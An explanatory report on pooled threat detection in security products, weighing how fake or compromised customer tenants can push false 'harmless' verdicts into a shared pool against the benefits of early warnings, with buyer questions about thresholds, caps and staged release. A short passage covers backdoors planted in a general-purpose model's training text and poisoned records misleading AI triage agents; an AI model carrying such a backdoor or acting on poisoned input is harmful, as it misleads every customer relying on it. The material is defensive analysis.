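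One gang can't attack 10,000 companies, so its own gain from fooling a vendor's detector stops growing fairly early as the vendor adds customers. But it could sell the method to others. Bursztein describes underground services that help criminals make their files undetectable, some with a warranty, and a way to get a false "harmless" verdict from a large vendor would be useful to such services. He also writes that many surges in new attacks begin when a method becomes very profitable. For example, when the price of bitcoin soared in late 2017, Google saw a wave of attempts to steal its cloud computing power to mine bitcoin.

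Attackers can also choose whom to attack. In the British survey, only 47% of businesses required two-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity besides a password. Companies that buy security products are presumably more likely to require it. But even if 99% of a vendor's 1,000 customers did, ten would not, and an attacker would need to find only one of them.

Attackers may be more likely to get in through large customers than small ones. Coalition's policyholders with more than $100 million in revenue filed 5.72 claims per 100, compared with 1.21 for those with less than $25 million. Coalition (2026) notes that large organizations give attackers far more to aim at. A vendor that moves from small customers to large ones may therefore raise its average *p* even if the new customers have better security teams.

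### One break-in, many tenants

Many small companies hire a managed service provider, an outside firm that runs the technology of dozens or hundreds of clients. An attacker who breaks into one provider can therefore reach all of its clients. In January 2025, a provider's administrator received a phishing email disguised as an alert from the provider's remote-management tool. According to Sophos' *Qilin affiliates spear-phish MSP ScreenConnect admin, targeting customers downstream*, the attackers obtained the administrator's credentials and launched ransomware attacks on the provider's customers.

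*Why Managed Service Providers Are Now Ground Zero for Attacks* (Sivesind, 2026) reports that ConnectWise, which sells software to such providers, has warned that attackers are passing over large, well-defended companies to get at providers. A break-in at ConnectWise in October 2026 reached even further. Someone stole a credential belonging to its Cloud Backup application, which clients had authorized to read and write data in their Microsoft 365 accounts. The credential worked at every client that had approved the application, whichever provider served it.

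Help Net Security's *ConnectWise suspends Cloud Backup service after attackers abuse its Microsoft 365 access* (2026) reports that Huntress, a security company that monitors smaller businesses, confirmed unauthorized access to at least 162 tenants. On October 15 the intruder went through customers' accounts in a fixed order, a few seconds apart, for less than two and a half hours. In one account, another ConnectWise application made itself an administrator and added new credentials to two trusted applications, one of which was Huntress's own. iTnews' *Stolen ConnectWise 'SkyKick' credential exposed Microsoft 365 tenants* (2026) reports that the new credentials would have worked until 2028, but Huntress found and removed them. Neither report describes an attempt to feed Huntress false data, but the intruder had obtained credentials for Huntress's application inside a customer's account.

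A week later, Cimpanu (2026), in *Supply chain attack lets ransomware group inside 40 shipping companies*, reported another break-in of this general kind. It is hard to say how often they happen. ITPro's *MSPs grow wary over supply chain security threats* cites a survey in which 43% of 350 provider leaders in Britain and Ireland reported an incident that reached their firm or its customers through a supplier. CyberSmart, which sells products for managing this risk, commissioned the survey, and the figure covers incidents of any severity.

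If break-ins are linked, a year with no compromised tenant is more likely for the same average *p*, because the compromises are concentrated in fewer years. In those years, the attacker gets many tenants at once. These tenants also tend to be similar, since a provider generally installs the same tools at all its clients. If hardly anyone else uses one of those tools, most of the tenants that report on it may be clients of the provider the attacker has just broken into.

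### One party posing as many

An attacker doesn't have to break into any customer's systems if it can become several customers. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) named this problem in peer-to-peer systems, which are networks of computers that cooperate with no one in charge. In a Sybil attack, one party forges several identities. Peer-to-peer systems protect themselves by giving several participants the same job, which helps only if the participants really are different.

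Douceur considered requiring each identity to solve a puzzle or store a lot of data, so that one computer posing as ten would have to do ten times the work. An attacker with ten times the resources of the weakest honest participant could still pass as ten. The test also fails unless everyone takes it at the same moment, because one computer could otherwise pass it repeatedly under new names. Letting accepted members vouch for newcomers fails once an attacker has enough identities to vouch for the rest. He concluded that, under realistic conditions, only a central authority that certifies identities can prevent the attack.

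Douceur's proof covers systems without a central authority, so it doesn't apply to pooled detection run by a security vendor. The vendor signs contracts with its customers and bills them, but paid invoices don't prove that two customers have different owners, and the vendor has little commercial reason to ask.

The cost of the attack depends on how the vendor combines reports. Suppose again that honest tenants have reported a malicious program, and that the vendor unblocks it if the average score falls below 0.9. If 100 honest tenants have reported, the attacker needs 12 fake tenants to defeat the average, 101 to defeat a majority and three to meet a fixed count of three. With 10,000 honest reporters, the attacker needs 1,112 fakes to defeat the average and 10,001 to defeat the majority, but still only three to meet the fixed count. If the smallest subscription cost $1,000 a year, those three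 would cost $3,000, a small fraction of an average ransom. If only three honest tenants have reported on the program, one fake defeats the average and four defeat the majority.

The obvious defense against a customer that sends thousands of reports is to limit how much each tenant can contribute, but this makes extra identities more valuable. Bursztein blames the widespread use of such limits for much of the black market in accounts and internet addresses.

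A pool can also count one opinion many times even when nobody is cheating. If a managed service provider's analysts grade alerts for 100 clients, the vendor sees 100 tenants in agreement, although one team made all the decisions. A confirmation rule that counts tenants would accept that team's mistake as confirmed.

### What a larger pool gives the defender

Growth also helps the vendor catch bad contributions, and the ConnectWise break-in shows how. Any single customer would have seen one sign-in by a backup program it had approved. Huntress could see sign-ins from the same unusual address, which belonged to a hosting company, at one customer after another. ConnectWise said it couldn't tell which customers' accounts the intruder had entered because it couldn't see into them. Huntress was looking for break-ins, not false verdicts, but a vendor could compare customers in the same way to notice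 that a dozen tenants had cleared the same obscure program within an hour.

A larger pool also lets the vendor estimate normal behavior more precisely. Suppose the rate at which tenants dismiss a certain alert has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. An average over ten tenants then has a standard error of about six points, and an average over 1,000 tenants has one of about 0.6. But the tenants still differ from each other as much as before. A precise average helps the vendor spot a tenant that dismisses far more alerts than the rest, but the vendor can't tell from it whether that tenant is malicious or merely unusual, like a bank that employs its own penetration testers.

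A more straightforward advantage of having more customers is having more money to check shared verdicts. If customers each pay $10,000 a year and the vendor spends 1% of its revenue on these checks, it has $10,000 to spend with 100 customers and $1 million with 10,000. The number of items to check grows too, but probably more slowly, since customers run many of the same programs. Some checks cost about the same however many customers there are. For example, Bursztein recommends that every new model correctly grade a curated set of known attacks and normal content before release.

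A larger pool also brings quicker complaints about false alarms, though not about missed attacks. If each affected customer has a 1% chance per hour of complaining, the vendor waits about an hour on average for the first complaint from 100 customers, and about 36 seconds from 10,000. The vendor then has to fix the error, and Microsoft needed up to eight hours to unblock the printer files in 2013.

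### Entry and influence together

A simple model can account for both the growing number of bad tenants and their shrinking influence. Its numbers are assumed, and the studies of pooled detection described so far don't measure the result. Suppose a malicious program is circulating and *p* is 1%. Honest tenants that report the program call it malicious. One attacker controls all the compromised tenants and has every one of them call it harmless. Harm per customer is the expected share of customers that treat the program as harmless.

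The calculation for equal-weight averaging assumes that every tenant reports and that customers act in proportion to the score, so a program with a score of 0.99 gets through at one customer in a hundred. On average, *pn* tenants are bad and each has an influence of 1/*n*, so the harm is *pn* × 1/*n* = *p* for any number of tenants. Under a fixed-count or majority rule, all customers receive the same verdict, so the harm is the chance that this verdict is wrong.

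| | 100 tenants | 1,000 tenants | 10,000 tenants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compromised tenants, on average | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Chance of at least one | 63% | over 99.9% | practically 100% |
| Harm per customer, equal-weight average | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Harm per customer, fixed count of three | 8% | 99.7% | practically 100% |
| Harm per customer, majority, if 5% of honest tenants report | 2% | under 0.0001% | practically 0% |
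| Harm per customer, majority, if 0.5% of honest tenants report | 47% | 88% | over 99.9% |

As the pool grows, averaging leaves each customer's risk unchanged, but the number of customers misled rises from one to ten to 100. The fixed count does badly because the number of compromised tenants grows while the attacker still needs only three.

Under the majority rule, growth can make a wrong majority more or less likely. Honest tenants report on a program only if they come across it, whereas an attacker can install it on any tenant it controls and report on it. If a program is common enough that the share of honest tenants reporting on it is larger than *p*, a wrong majority becomes less likely as the vendor grows, and if every tenant reports, the chance is already negligible with 100 tenants. If the program is so rare that the share is smaller than *p*, a wrong majority becomes more likely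 as the vendor grows.

The assumption that all the bad tenants back the same program is pessimistic. Most compromised companies are breached by unrelated criminals who use different tools and have no interest in each other's. If each criminal backs only its own program, three of them will hardly ever back the same one, and the fixed count's 99.7% is far too high. That figure becomes realistic if a single attacker buys three subscriptions or breaks into a service provider.

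Dropping the assumption of independence can lower the risk under the fixed count and raise it under the majority rule. Suppose the vendor's 1,000 tenants are the clients of ten providers, 100 each. Attackers can get in only through a provider, and each provider has a 1% chance of being compromised in a year. The chance that at least one is compromised is 9.6%, so under the fixed count the chance of harm drops from 99.7% to 9.6%. Under the majority rule, for the program that 5% of honest tenants report, the chance of harm rises from almost nothing to 9.6%, because the compromised provider's 100 clients outvote about 45 honest reporters. With 10,000 tenants and 100 providers of the same size, one provider's clients would be outvoted by about 495 honest reporters. Growth would then help, unless each provider's client base grew as fast as the vendor's or many providers relied on one supplier,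 as they did on ConnectWise.

### When growth adds more risk than protection

These risks must be weighed against the protection that growth adds, which shrinks quickly as a vendor gets larger. At best, the first victim's warning protects (*m* − 1) / *m* of the *m* customers that a campaign targets. Suppose the campaign targets 2% of customers, so *m* is 2 at a vendor with 100 customers and 20 at one with 1,000. Suppose also that a false verdict cancels the warning completely. The table shows how far the chance of a false verdict would have to rise from zero to offset the benefit of growing tenfold.

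| Growth in customers | Share protected if no verdict is false | Rise in the chance of a false verdict that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 100 to 1,000 | 50% to 95% | 47 points |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 95% to 99.5% | 4.5 points |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 99.5% to 99.95% | 0.45 points |

Growth can benefit a small vendor's customers even if it adds a lot of risk, but for a very large vendor even a small added risk can outweigh the benefit. In the model, averaging keeps the risk constant as the vendor grows, so growth always helps, though by less each time. With the fixed count and one coordinated attacker, growth does harm from the start. The share protected, after allowing for false verdicts, falls from 46% with 100 customers to 0.3% with 1,000. For a vendor with 10,000 customers, a prize ten times as large might well attract enough extra attackers to raise the risk by half a percentage point,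 whichever rule the vendor uses.

The figures also apply only if a false verdict does no more than cancel the warning. If it also overrides a customer's own software, that customer may be worse off than if it had never joined the pool, and the vendor can accept even less extra risk.

Adding customers helps most against attacks that few customers ever see. If a campaign hits only one company in 10,000, a vendor with 10,000 customers can expect one victim among them and protects nobody, while a vendor with 100,000 can expect ten and could protect nine of them. But these attacks also produce the fewest honest reports to outweigh a false one.

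## Waiting for confirmation, or keeping customers apart

A vendor can limit contamination by waiting until several customers report the same thing before acting on it for everyone. It can also keep what it learns from each customer within that customer's tenant, which is called isolation. Either method protects customers from one another's mistakes but also withholds some correct warnings.

### What each extra report costs

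Suppose a vendor shares a finding only after *k* customers have reported it. This number is the confirmation threshold. In a campaign that hits *m* of the vendor's customers, the first *k* get no warning, so the share protected is at best

(*m* − *k*) / *m*

With *k* = 1, this is the earlier formula for a warning from the first victim. If *m* is no larger than *k*, the warning protects nobody.

| Customers hit (*m*) | One report | Two reports | Three reports | Five reports |
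|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 90% | 80% | 70% | 50% |
| 100 | 99% | 98% | 97% | 95% |

Each additional report that a threshold requires leaves one more customer unprotected. That lowers the share of targeted customers protected by one percentage point in a campaign that hits 100 customers and by 33 points in one that hits three, so a threshold weakens protection only slightly against mass attacks but substantially against narrow ones.

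The table assumes that every victim notices the attack. If only one in ten does, it takes an average of 30 victims to get three reports. Waiting for the third report instead of acting on the first then lowers the share protected from 90% to 70% in a campaign that hits 100 customers, and from 35% to under 2% in a campaign that hits ten.

The right threshold also depends on how many customers use the program. If 10,000 customers run a harmless program and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of wrongly reporting it, as in the earlier example, the vendor has to wait for 22 reports to keep the chance of a wrong block below 0.1%. A campaign that hits ten customers would never produce that many. A file that only a few customers have needs only a few reports, however large the vendor is. That suits new malware, which hardly anyone has at first, but an attacker with three subscriptions could also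 supply the few reports needed.

### A service that waits

Peter Bassill, one of the makers of EmilyAI, describes a threshold of this kind in the product, an AI analyst that companies can use as a managed service or run on their own hardware. The service shares a pattern with other customers only after it has appeared at a minimum number of customers, always more than one, and a "cool-off period" has then passed. The minimum can differ between types of indicator, but it can't go below a documented floor. Bassill doesn't say what the numbers are or how often the rule has stopped a wrong finding.

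The rule is meant to keep customers anonymous. An unusual pattern of network lookups can identify a company even after the vendor has removed its name, but the pattern no longer points to one company once several have shown it. The delay also makes it harder to work out from the timing who was attacked. Bassill accepts that a finding is most useful to a second customer before the attack reaches that customer, and calls the trade-off between early warning and anonymity "irreducible."

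He is probably right about anonymity, since only other customers can hide the first one. But a vendor can sometimes check a finding's accuracy without a second victim. If one customer reports a file that encrypts everything on a disk and demands payment, an analyst can run it in a test environment to see what it does. That takes less time than waiting for the same file to hit another company. The cool-off period improves accuracy only if somebody uses it to check the finding.

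Collecting more reports helps least when a verdict depends on local permission. If three banks clear the same remote-control program because their own penetration testers use it, all three verdicts are correct, but they don't apply to a hospital.

EmilyAI's records could help undo mistakes. According to Bassill, a tamper-evident log records each finding the service shares, the customer it came from, the time and the policy version in force. If a finding turns out to be wrong, the vendor can look up which customer it came from and check what else that customer contributed.

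### Fast campaigns and slow ones

The pace of an attack determines whether the required number of reports or the delay does more harm. In National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed*, CrowdStrike's researchers describe a campaign that began on October 17, 2026 and targeted more than 200 organizations. Within 11 days, they saw the attackers use ARTEX, a penetration-testing tool in which a language model directs the attack, against targets in at least 14 countries.

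Suppose 10 of 200 such targets (5%) were a vendor's customers, and the attackers reached one of the ten each morning. Sharing the first report immediately would protect the other nine. If the vendor waited for three reports, it could warn the others on the third morning and protect seven. If it then waited another 60 hours, the warning would go out on the fifth evening and protect only five.

The ConnectWise break-in was much faster, with only seconds between customers and a total duration of less than two and a half hours. Legal 500's *FBI Warns Of AI-Driven Cyberattacks Operating At "Machine Speed"* (2026) reports that the FBI identified attempted sign-ins at more than 2,250 tenants. If the first few customers had noticed at once, waiting for a third report would have taken only seconds. A three-hour cool-off would have lasted longer than the whole attack.

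When the first report arrives, the vendor doesn't know which kind of campaign it is facing. A fixed delay that is tolerable for one kind can make the warning useless for the other.

A late warning can still help customers whom the attackers have already reached. Stairwell keeps every file it collects from a customer and checks them all again when researchers publish something new, so a file that nobody could classify three months ago may turn out to belong to a known campaign. This is useful against intruders who spend weeks inside a network, but less so against the fastest attackers in the FBI's alert, who went from choosing a target to gaining administrator-level access in less than three hours.

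### Alerts, blocks and suppressed alerts

Vendors don't need the same threshold for everything they share. A shared finding may add an alert, block a program or suppress an alert that would otherwise have appeared, and mistakes in these actions have very different costs. Let *W* be the cost to a customer of acting on a wrong finding, and *S* the saving from acting on a right one. Acting is worthwhile if the chance that the finding is right exceeds

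*W* / (*W* + *S*)

Suppose looking into an alert costs $50 of an analyst's time, blocking a legitimate program costs $2,500 in lost work, and missing an attack costs $5,000 on average.

| Shared action | Cost if wrong | Saving if right | Worthwhile if the chance of being right exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add an alert | $50 | $5,000 | 1% |
| Block a program | $2,500 | $5,000 | 33% |
| Suppress an alert | $5,000 | $50 | 99% |

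Suppose customers' verdicts are right nine times in ten, and an item is as likely to be malicious as harmless before anyone reports it. One verdict then has a 90% chance of being right, two independent verdicts that agree have a 98.8% chance, and three have a 99.9% chance. One verdict would be enough to add an alert or block a file, while suppressing an alert would take three.

A single report is still a poor reason to block a program that 10,000 customers use, because the lack of reports from the other 9,999 is evidence that it is harmless. The calculation for suppression works only if the verdicts are independent, and the three banks' verdicts aren't, because they all come from the same kind of local exception. A vendor might therefore do best to share findings that something is malicious, but apply a verdict that something is harmless only to the customer who gave it.

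The threshold should also be higher for actions that are hard to reverse. An analyst can close a needless alert in minutes, and the vendor can lift a block once customers complain. Suppressing an alert is technically the easiest of the three to undo, but someone first has to notice that the alert is missing.

The CrowdStrike outage of July 19, 2024 shows the damage that immediate worldwide release can do when an action is hard to reverse. A faulty update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the machines had to be repaired by hand. The error was in CrowdStrike's own content, not a customer's data, so neither a confirmation threshold nor isolation would have prevented it.

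A vendor can reduce that risk by releasing to a small group of customers first. It can also start with a mild action and move to a stronger one as reports come in. In a campaign against ten customers, a vendor that blocks only after three reports protects seven. If it also sends an alert after the first report, the second and third victims have some warning. If customers act in time on half of these alerts, the expected number of customers protected rises from seven to eight.

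eSentire leaves the strong actions to people. Its AI system collects evidence and writes up an investigation, but it can't isolate a machine or take any other direct action until a person approves. A wrong finding from the pool then has to get past someone who can check it against the customer's situation. The review adds a delay of its own, which matters when an intruder needs only a few hours, and it protects customers only if the reviewer sometimes says no.

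### Learning from one customer at a time

Radiant Security, which sells AI agents for triage, doesn't use customer data to train shared models. Its reasons are mostly about confidentiality and control. Customers may not have agreed to the use of their data for training, and the law may forbid it. Training data also describes a customer's network in detail, and attackers can extract some sensitive information even from a trained model. If a customer's data improves a vendor's model, the vendor owns the improvement, and the customer can't take it to a competitor. The vendor can also change the model at any time, so its accuracy may shift without warning.

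Radiant doesn't mention contamination, although isolation addresses it more directly than it does some of the problems Radiant lists. Radiant concedes that an isolated product may take longer to protect its other customers when a new threat appears at one of them.

Darktrace, a British company that monitors networks and email, also sees isolation as a better way to detect attacks. Its software learns how each organization's users and devices normally behave and flags departures from that pattern. Darktrace's *Moving Beyond XDR to Achieve True Cyber Resilience* argues that vendors who collect data centrally have to analyze it, write rules and retrain their models before they can distribute a new detection, which gives attackers time. Its example is from December 2021, when a serious flaw came to light in Log4j, a widely used piece of software, and most vendors needed time to catch up.

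Darktrace's second argument, in *Breaking Down ICES*, an article on email security, is that models trained across many customers overlook differences between organizations of different sizes and industries, and between individual employees. This is the problem of the benign positive again, and it is a strong argument for learning locally. A third advantage, according to Darktrace's *Navigating Buying and Adoption Journeys for AI Cybersecurity Tools* (2024), is that keeping the work close to the customer's data improves privacy and lowers the cost of moving data.

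A single-customer system has an advantage against an attack that no other customer has seen. *Ryuk Ransomware Targeting Major Companies* (Heinemeyer, 2019) describes a break-in at a large firm that was trying out Darktrace's software. The software flagged an administrator's account that had never appeared on that network, and later a device making encrypted connections to several unusual addresses. Nobody at the firm acted on the alerts, and within 12 hours the ransomware had encrypted more than 200,000 files.

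The case shows that local learning can detect such an attack, but not that pooling would have missed it. The intruders used TrickBot, a malicious program that many vendors could recognize. They had broken in through a part of the network that Darktrace's software wasn't monitoring. Heinemeyer, a Darktrace employee, says its automatic response would have stopped the attack within seconds, but the firm hadn't switched it on.

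### How good an isolated product has to be

An isolated customer depends on its own product to notice an attack. Suppose a campaign targets ten customers, and each one's product has the same chance of stopping the attack by itself. In a pooled service, each success also counts as a report, and once the vendor has enough reports, it sends a warning that protects everyone the attackers haven't yet reached. The table shows the expected share of the ten customers that the attack harms.

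| Chance that a customer's own product stops the attack | Isolation | Pooled, three reports needed | Pooled, one report needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 89% | 59% |
| 50% | 50% | 29% | 10% |
| 90% | 10% | 3% | 1% |

If attacks are hard to notice, a threshold of three removes nearly all the benefit of pooling. If products stop half of the attacks by themselves, pooling helps a lot even with the threshold.

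An isolated product can still protect its customer better than a pooled service if learning from that one customer helps it stop more attacks. To match a pooled service whose products each stop 50% of attacks, it would have to stop 71% if the service waits for three reports, and 90% if it acts on one. These figures favor the pool because they assume that every warning is right and arrives at once. Darktrace in effect disputes the second assumption when it argues that distribution is slow. The nearest independent evidence is the experiment with 70 organizations' firewall logs, in which an organization's own records gave better predictions overall than a simple pool did. But that experiment predicted which addresses would attack next, so it provides only limited evidence about recognizing an intrusion under way.

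Isolation also doesn't stop an attacker from misleading the system at the customer they have broken into. If that customer is the only source of data, no other data dilutes the false input. If the intruder moves slowly enough, the software may learn to classify their activity as normal. But isolation limits the damage to that customer.

### What isolated products still share

A promise not to train on customer data doesn't prevent a vendor from sharing findings between customers. eSentire, for example, keeps customer data out of model training, but its staff and software relay what they find at one customer to the rest. The company also says it has controls against "data poisoning", although it doesn't train the models itself. Those controls are sensible because the models read records and earlier findings, and a false entry there can mislead them even if they are never trained on it.

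Products that use the same general-purpose model also share its weaknesses. If an attacker planted a backdoor through the model's original training text, every customer would have it, however carefully the vendor kept their data apart. Customers also get the same detection rules and software updates from the vendor. Many isolated products consult outside sources too. When Radiant's agents encounter an unfamiliar threat, one of them looks it up in the customer's own records and in approved external sources. If an external source is wrong, every customer whose agent consults it may get the wrong answer.

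Darktrace's products have shared parts too. Its investigation software, Cyber AI Analyst, learned by observing Darktrace's experts investigate threats from across the customer base, a collection that Darktrace (2021) said had been growing for four years. As with CrowdStrike's triage agent, a habit of those experts could reach every customer. A newer component, DIGEST, predicts which incidents are likely to become serious. Darktrace (2026) says it trained DIGEST on more than a million anonymized incident graphs, which map how the events in an incident connect. Darktrace's *AI Uncovered* (2025) introduced DIGEST as a way to score and prioritize incidents. An error learned in training would therefore push a real attack down the analysts' list at many customers at once, though the local software would still have flagged it.

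Darktrace's threat researchers now go further and compare alerts from different customers to find campaigns. *From One Alert to a Wider Campaign*, published on November 5, 2026, describes the method, which starts with alerts that the local software has already raised, stripped of details that identify the customer. Fixed rules convert the remaining details, such as the address contacted and the port (the numbered channel a connection uses), into a list of numbers, so that similar alerts get similar lists. The software then groups alerts whose lists are close together. A researcher examines any group that spans several customers.

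In one case, the method found groups of alerts from dozens of customers whose machines had made encrypted connections through an unusual port to addresses with machine-generated names. The researchers searched the rest of the customer base and found the same names reused under different domains, some of which led to the same server. Drawing on research published by others, they concluded that the activity probably belonged to POPA, a botnet (a network of hijacked computers). Another group of alerts was connected with secret cryptocurrency mining.

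The method avoids some of the dangers of pooled verdicts because it compares the contents of alerts, so a customer who wrongly closes an alert as harmless has no obvious way to influence the others. But it can find a group only after several customers have had similar alerts, so it also works as a confirmation threshold. It can't reveal a campaign that hits only one customer, and in the botnet case dozens had already been affected. A faulty update to a popular program might also cause the same odd alert at dozens of companies, and the researcher would have to recognize it as harmless.

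Darktrace says the method is still under development. It has published the two successes but not how many groups produced no finding or how many customers received a warning in time. An earlier case suggests that comparing customers can at least be quick. Darktrace's *Why Trust Is the New Attack Surface* (2026) reports that recurring anomalies at several customers led the company's researchers to a campaign involving Hola VPN, a service for disguising internet traffic, before anyone had issued a public advisory.

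### Receiving without contributing

Some customers would like the pool's warnings without sending it any data. Stairwell's private store offers something close to this. The company argues that submitting a file to a public service lets attackers learn when a victim found their program and which version they need to replace. Copying a warning takes almost no effort, so a customer who receives warnings without contributing data doesn't leave fewer for the others.

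Warnings come later when some customers don't contribute. If a vendor waits for three reports and half of the victims contribute, six customers on average will be hit before it can warn anyone. In a campaign that targets ten customers, the share protected falls from 70% with full contribution to about 41%. If one report is enough, the share falls from 90% to 80%. Vendors that set a high threshold therefore have more reason to insist on contributions.

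Each customer, however, has little reason to contribute, because its reports protect the others and not itself. ExtraHop deals with this by not letting customers of its cloud product turn sharing off. Bassill's service asks for consent, and customers who run EmilyAI on their own hardware get no shared findings. Darktrace's customers differ in what they send back. *How Darktrace AI Protects 8,400 Customers* (Stockdale, 2023) bases its figures only on deployments with a setting named "Call Home" enabled, which implies that others had left it off.

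A customer that receives shared detections without contributing data can't contaminate the pool but is still exposed to everyone else's errors. It may be more exposed than a contributor, because the shared model doesn't learn that the customer's unusual software is normal.

A vendor could also send findings to every customer but accept reports only from those it has vetted. Suppose it has 10,000 customers, accepts reports from 500, and shares a finding only after three of them report it. If each vetted customer has a 0.1% chance of being compromised in a year, the chance that attackers control at least three of them is about 1.4%. If all 10,000 could report and each had a 1% chance of being compromised, attackers would be practically certain to control at least three.

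Accepting reports only from vetted contributors slows detection. If a campaign hits 200 of the 10,000 customers in random order, about ten of them will be contributors, and even if all ten notice the attack, the third report will arrive only after about 55 customers have been hit. The warning can then protect about 73% of the 200, compared with 98.5% if every customer contributed. Vetting also doesn't stop an attacker from buying a subscription just to receive the shared findings and learn which of its tools the vendor can recognize.

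## What security buyers should ask for

Vendors rarely publish the limits and thresholds that determine how far one customer's mistake can spread, so buyers have to ask for them. Each demand in the table is based on a way pooled detection can fail.

| Demand | Ask the vendor | A good answer contains | Evidence to request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data flows | Which of our data leaves our tenant, and what does it change for others? | Every kind of data, including verdicts, with its destination and how long it stays there | The contract clause and a copy of what we sent last month |
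| Limits on influence | How far can one customer move the verdict on one item, and the whole model? | A cap for each item, an overall cap, and a rule for tenants under common control | The largest share any customer has actually reached, per item and overall |
| Confirmation | How many independent reports does each action need before it reaches us? | Separate rules for adding an alert, blocking a program and suppressing an alert | A list of our alerts that other customers' verdicts suppressed last quarter |
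| Staged release | Can we choose which of our machines get a change first, and stop it? | Release groups that we assign, a pause control and a test on our own past cases | A demonstration and the latest test results |
| Origin and withdrawal | Where did this verdict come from, and how fast can you remove it? | A record for each shared verdict and a maximum time for removing it | The log of a real withdrawal |
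| Hostile-tenant test | What happened when you attacked your own pool? | The number of fake tenants it took to change a verdict on common and rare items | An independent tester's report |
| Opting out | What do we lose if we stop contributing, receiving or both? | Separate choices, and a date by which our past data is gone | Results with and without the pool for customers like us |
| Notice and liability | What will you do if a shared verdict was wrong? | A deadline for telling us, a list of our affected alerts and a sum of money | A sample notice and the contract clause |

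### Which data leaves, and what it changes

A vendor can promise not to train on customer data and still share findings, so buyers should ask separately where telemetry, indicators, verdicts and analysts' notes go.

Microsoft's published account from 2024 shows what an answer might look like. A benign-positive grade feeds both the regional triage model, for up to 180 days, and TITAN's reputation scores. A customer would still need to ask how much the grade counts in each, and whether the account is still accurate.

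One of EmilyAI's makers competes with the vendors he criticizes, but he suggests three fair questions for any vendor of AI security products. Which of our data trains your model, and on what schedule? How do you anonymize it before combining it with other customers' data? Do you record our consent once, or for every finding you share? He wants the answer to the first question in the contract, not only in the marketing. He also notes that if a vendor says it combines no customer data, the customer gets no shared protection, which gives buyers a way to check the vendor's slogans.

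However, these three questions cover only what a customer sends out. A customer could get perfect answers to all of them and still not know whether another company's verdict can close its own alerts.

### Why an overall cap isn't enough

Bursztein, who draws on the defense of Gmail's spam filter against false reports, recommends three safeguards for training data. The first is to prevent any small group from supplying a large share of it, either by capping each contributor's examples or by giving less weight to each additional one. For example, if a customer's first report counts in full, its second counts half, its third a third, and so on, then 50,000 reports from one customer count as about 11, and ten from another as about three.

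An overall cap on each customer's share of the training data does not, on its own, stop one customer from dominating the verdicts on rare items. Suppose a vendor lets each customer supply at most 1% of a training set of 46,000 incidents, which is 460. If one customer uses all 460 on a type of incident that the other customers together have graded only five times, it supplies 99% of the verdicts on that type and stays within the cap.

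A second cap, on each customer's share of the verdicts on a single item, closes most of that gap. If the cap is 10% and the other customers have graded 900 incidents of a type, the vendor counts at most 100 of one customer's verdicts. If the others have graded only five, all of that customer's verdicts together count as less than one verdict. The cap can't work for an item that only one customer has reported, because that customer's share is always 100%. The vendor then has to limit what the verdict can do, for example by letting it add an alert at other companies but never remove one.

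Because a contributor can get around a per-customer cap by posing as several customers, buyers should also ask whether tenants under common control, such as one service provider's clients, count as a single contributor.

### Stricter rules for suppressing alerts

Under the earlier cost estimates, suppressing an alert based on other customers' verdicts is worthwhile only if the suppression is correct more than 99% of the time. A buyer can check this by having an analyst review a random sample of the suppressed alerts, which requires the vendor to have a list of them. If the analyst checks 300 and finds no mistakes, the buyer can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the suppressions are mistaken. At $50 a check, the review costs $15,000, so a small firm would want the vendor to do it and share the results.

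Bursztein also advises against tying penalties directly to users' feedback. The defender should first judge whether the feedback is authentic and combine it with other signals. He is writing about people who report innocent content to get it penalized, but the advice applies at least as well to reports meant to get content cleared, which was the goal of the spammers who attacked Gmail.

EmilyAI's service comes closest to meeting this demand, but its minimum number of customers varies with the type of indicator, not the action. eSentire requires a person to approve strong actions. None of the vendors described so far appears to publish a stricter minimum for suppressing alerts.

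### What a staged release can catch

In a staged release, the vendor sends a change to one group of machines, called a ring, and watches for trouble before sending it to the next. After the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, Microsoft pressed other security vendors to release updates this way. It met with them that September, and its *Taking steps that drive resiliency and security for Windows customers* (2024) describes gradual release as a core principle and the ability to pause or reverse an update as a challenge they all face. According to CRN's *Microsoft OS Security CVP Weston Is Working With Competitors*, David Weston, who runs operating-system security at Microsoft, said that rings guard against false assumptions about, for example, customers' location and hardware.

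Customers already have some control over how updates reach their machines. Microsoft lets customers of Defender for Endpoint, its product for protecting individual computers, assign each group of devices to an update ring. *Microsoft AMDR*, by the security vendor WatchGuard, describes a console in which administrators set update policies for the whole organization, a group of machines or a single machine.

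Rings work well for catching crashes and false alarms, which somebody notices quickly, but they rarely catch missed attacks. Suppose a vendor sends a faulty change to 100 customers a day before everyone else, and the change hides an attack that each customer has a 1% chance of facing in a year. The chance that any of the 100 faces the attack that day is about one in 365, so the vendor would almost certainly conclude that the change was safe.

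Bursztein's other two safeguards are better because they don't depend on an attack happening first. One is to compare each new model with the previous one on the same traffic, for instance by running the new model silently alongside the old. Microsoft compares successive Guided Response models, but only by a single overall score. It tested the model on 9,160 incidents in one region. If ten of those were of a rare type and a new version misjudged them all, the share of correct verdicts would fall by only about a tenth of a percentage point. Buyers should therefore ask for the comparison by type of alert.

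A comparison with last week's model also misses slow change. A model that gets one point worse each week passes a two-point limit every time and is ten points worse after ten weeks. Bursztein's third safeguard catches this because every new model must pass the same fixed test set. The vendor's own staff should decide the correct answers for the test set, so that customers' common mistakes don't become the standard.

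A buyer could keep its own small test set, with 20 past attacks and 20 harmless oddities such as its testers' remote-control program, and ask the vendor to run each major new model on it before release. The test would be coarse, since a model that missed 5% of such attacks would miss at least one of the 20 only about 64% of the time. But it would cover the buyer's own exceptions, which a vendor's general set can't.

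### Finding a wrong verdict and removing it

When a shared verdict turns out to be wrong, the vendor needs to know which customer it came from, what else that customer contributed and who relied on it. EmilyAI's log is designed to show the first two. A good record also shows who relied on the verdict, because withdrawing it doesn't reopen the alerts it closed. Customers need a list of those alerts so they can review them.

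The time a vendor states for withdrawing a verdict should depend on where the verdict is kept. TITAN takes in new data every hour, so an hour or two seems a reasonable limit for removing an entry from a list, and deleting a stored case should take no longer. Removing it from a model may have to wait for the next training run, which for Guided Response is up to a week away. Until then, the vendor can stop the model from acting automatically on that type of alert.

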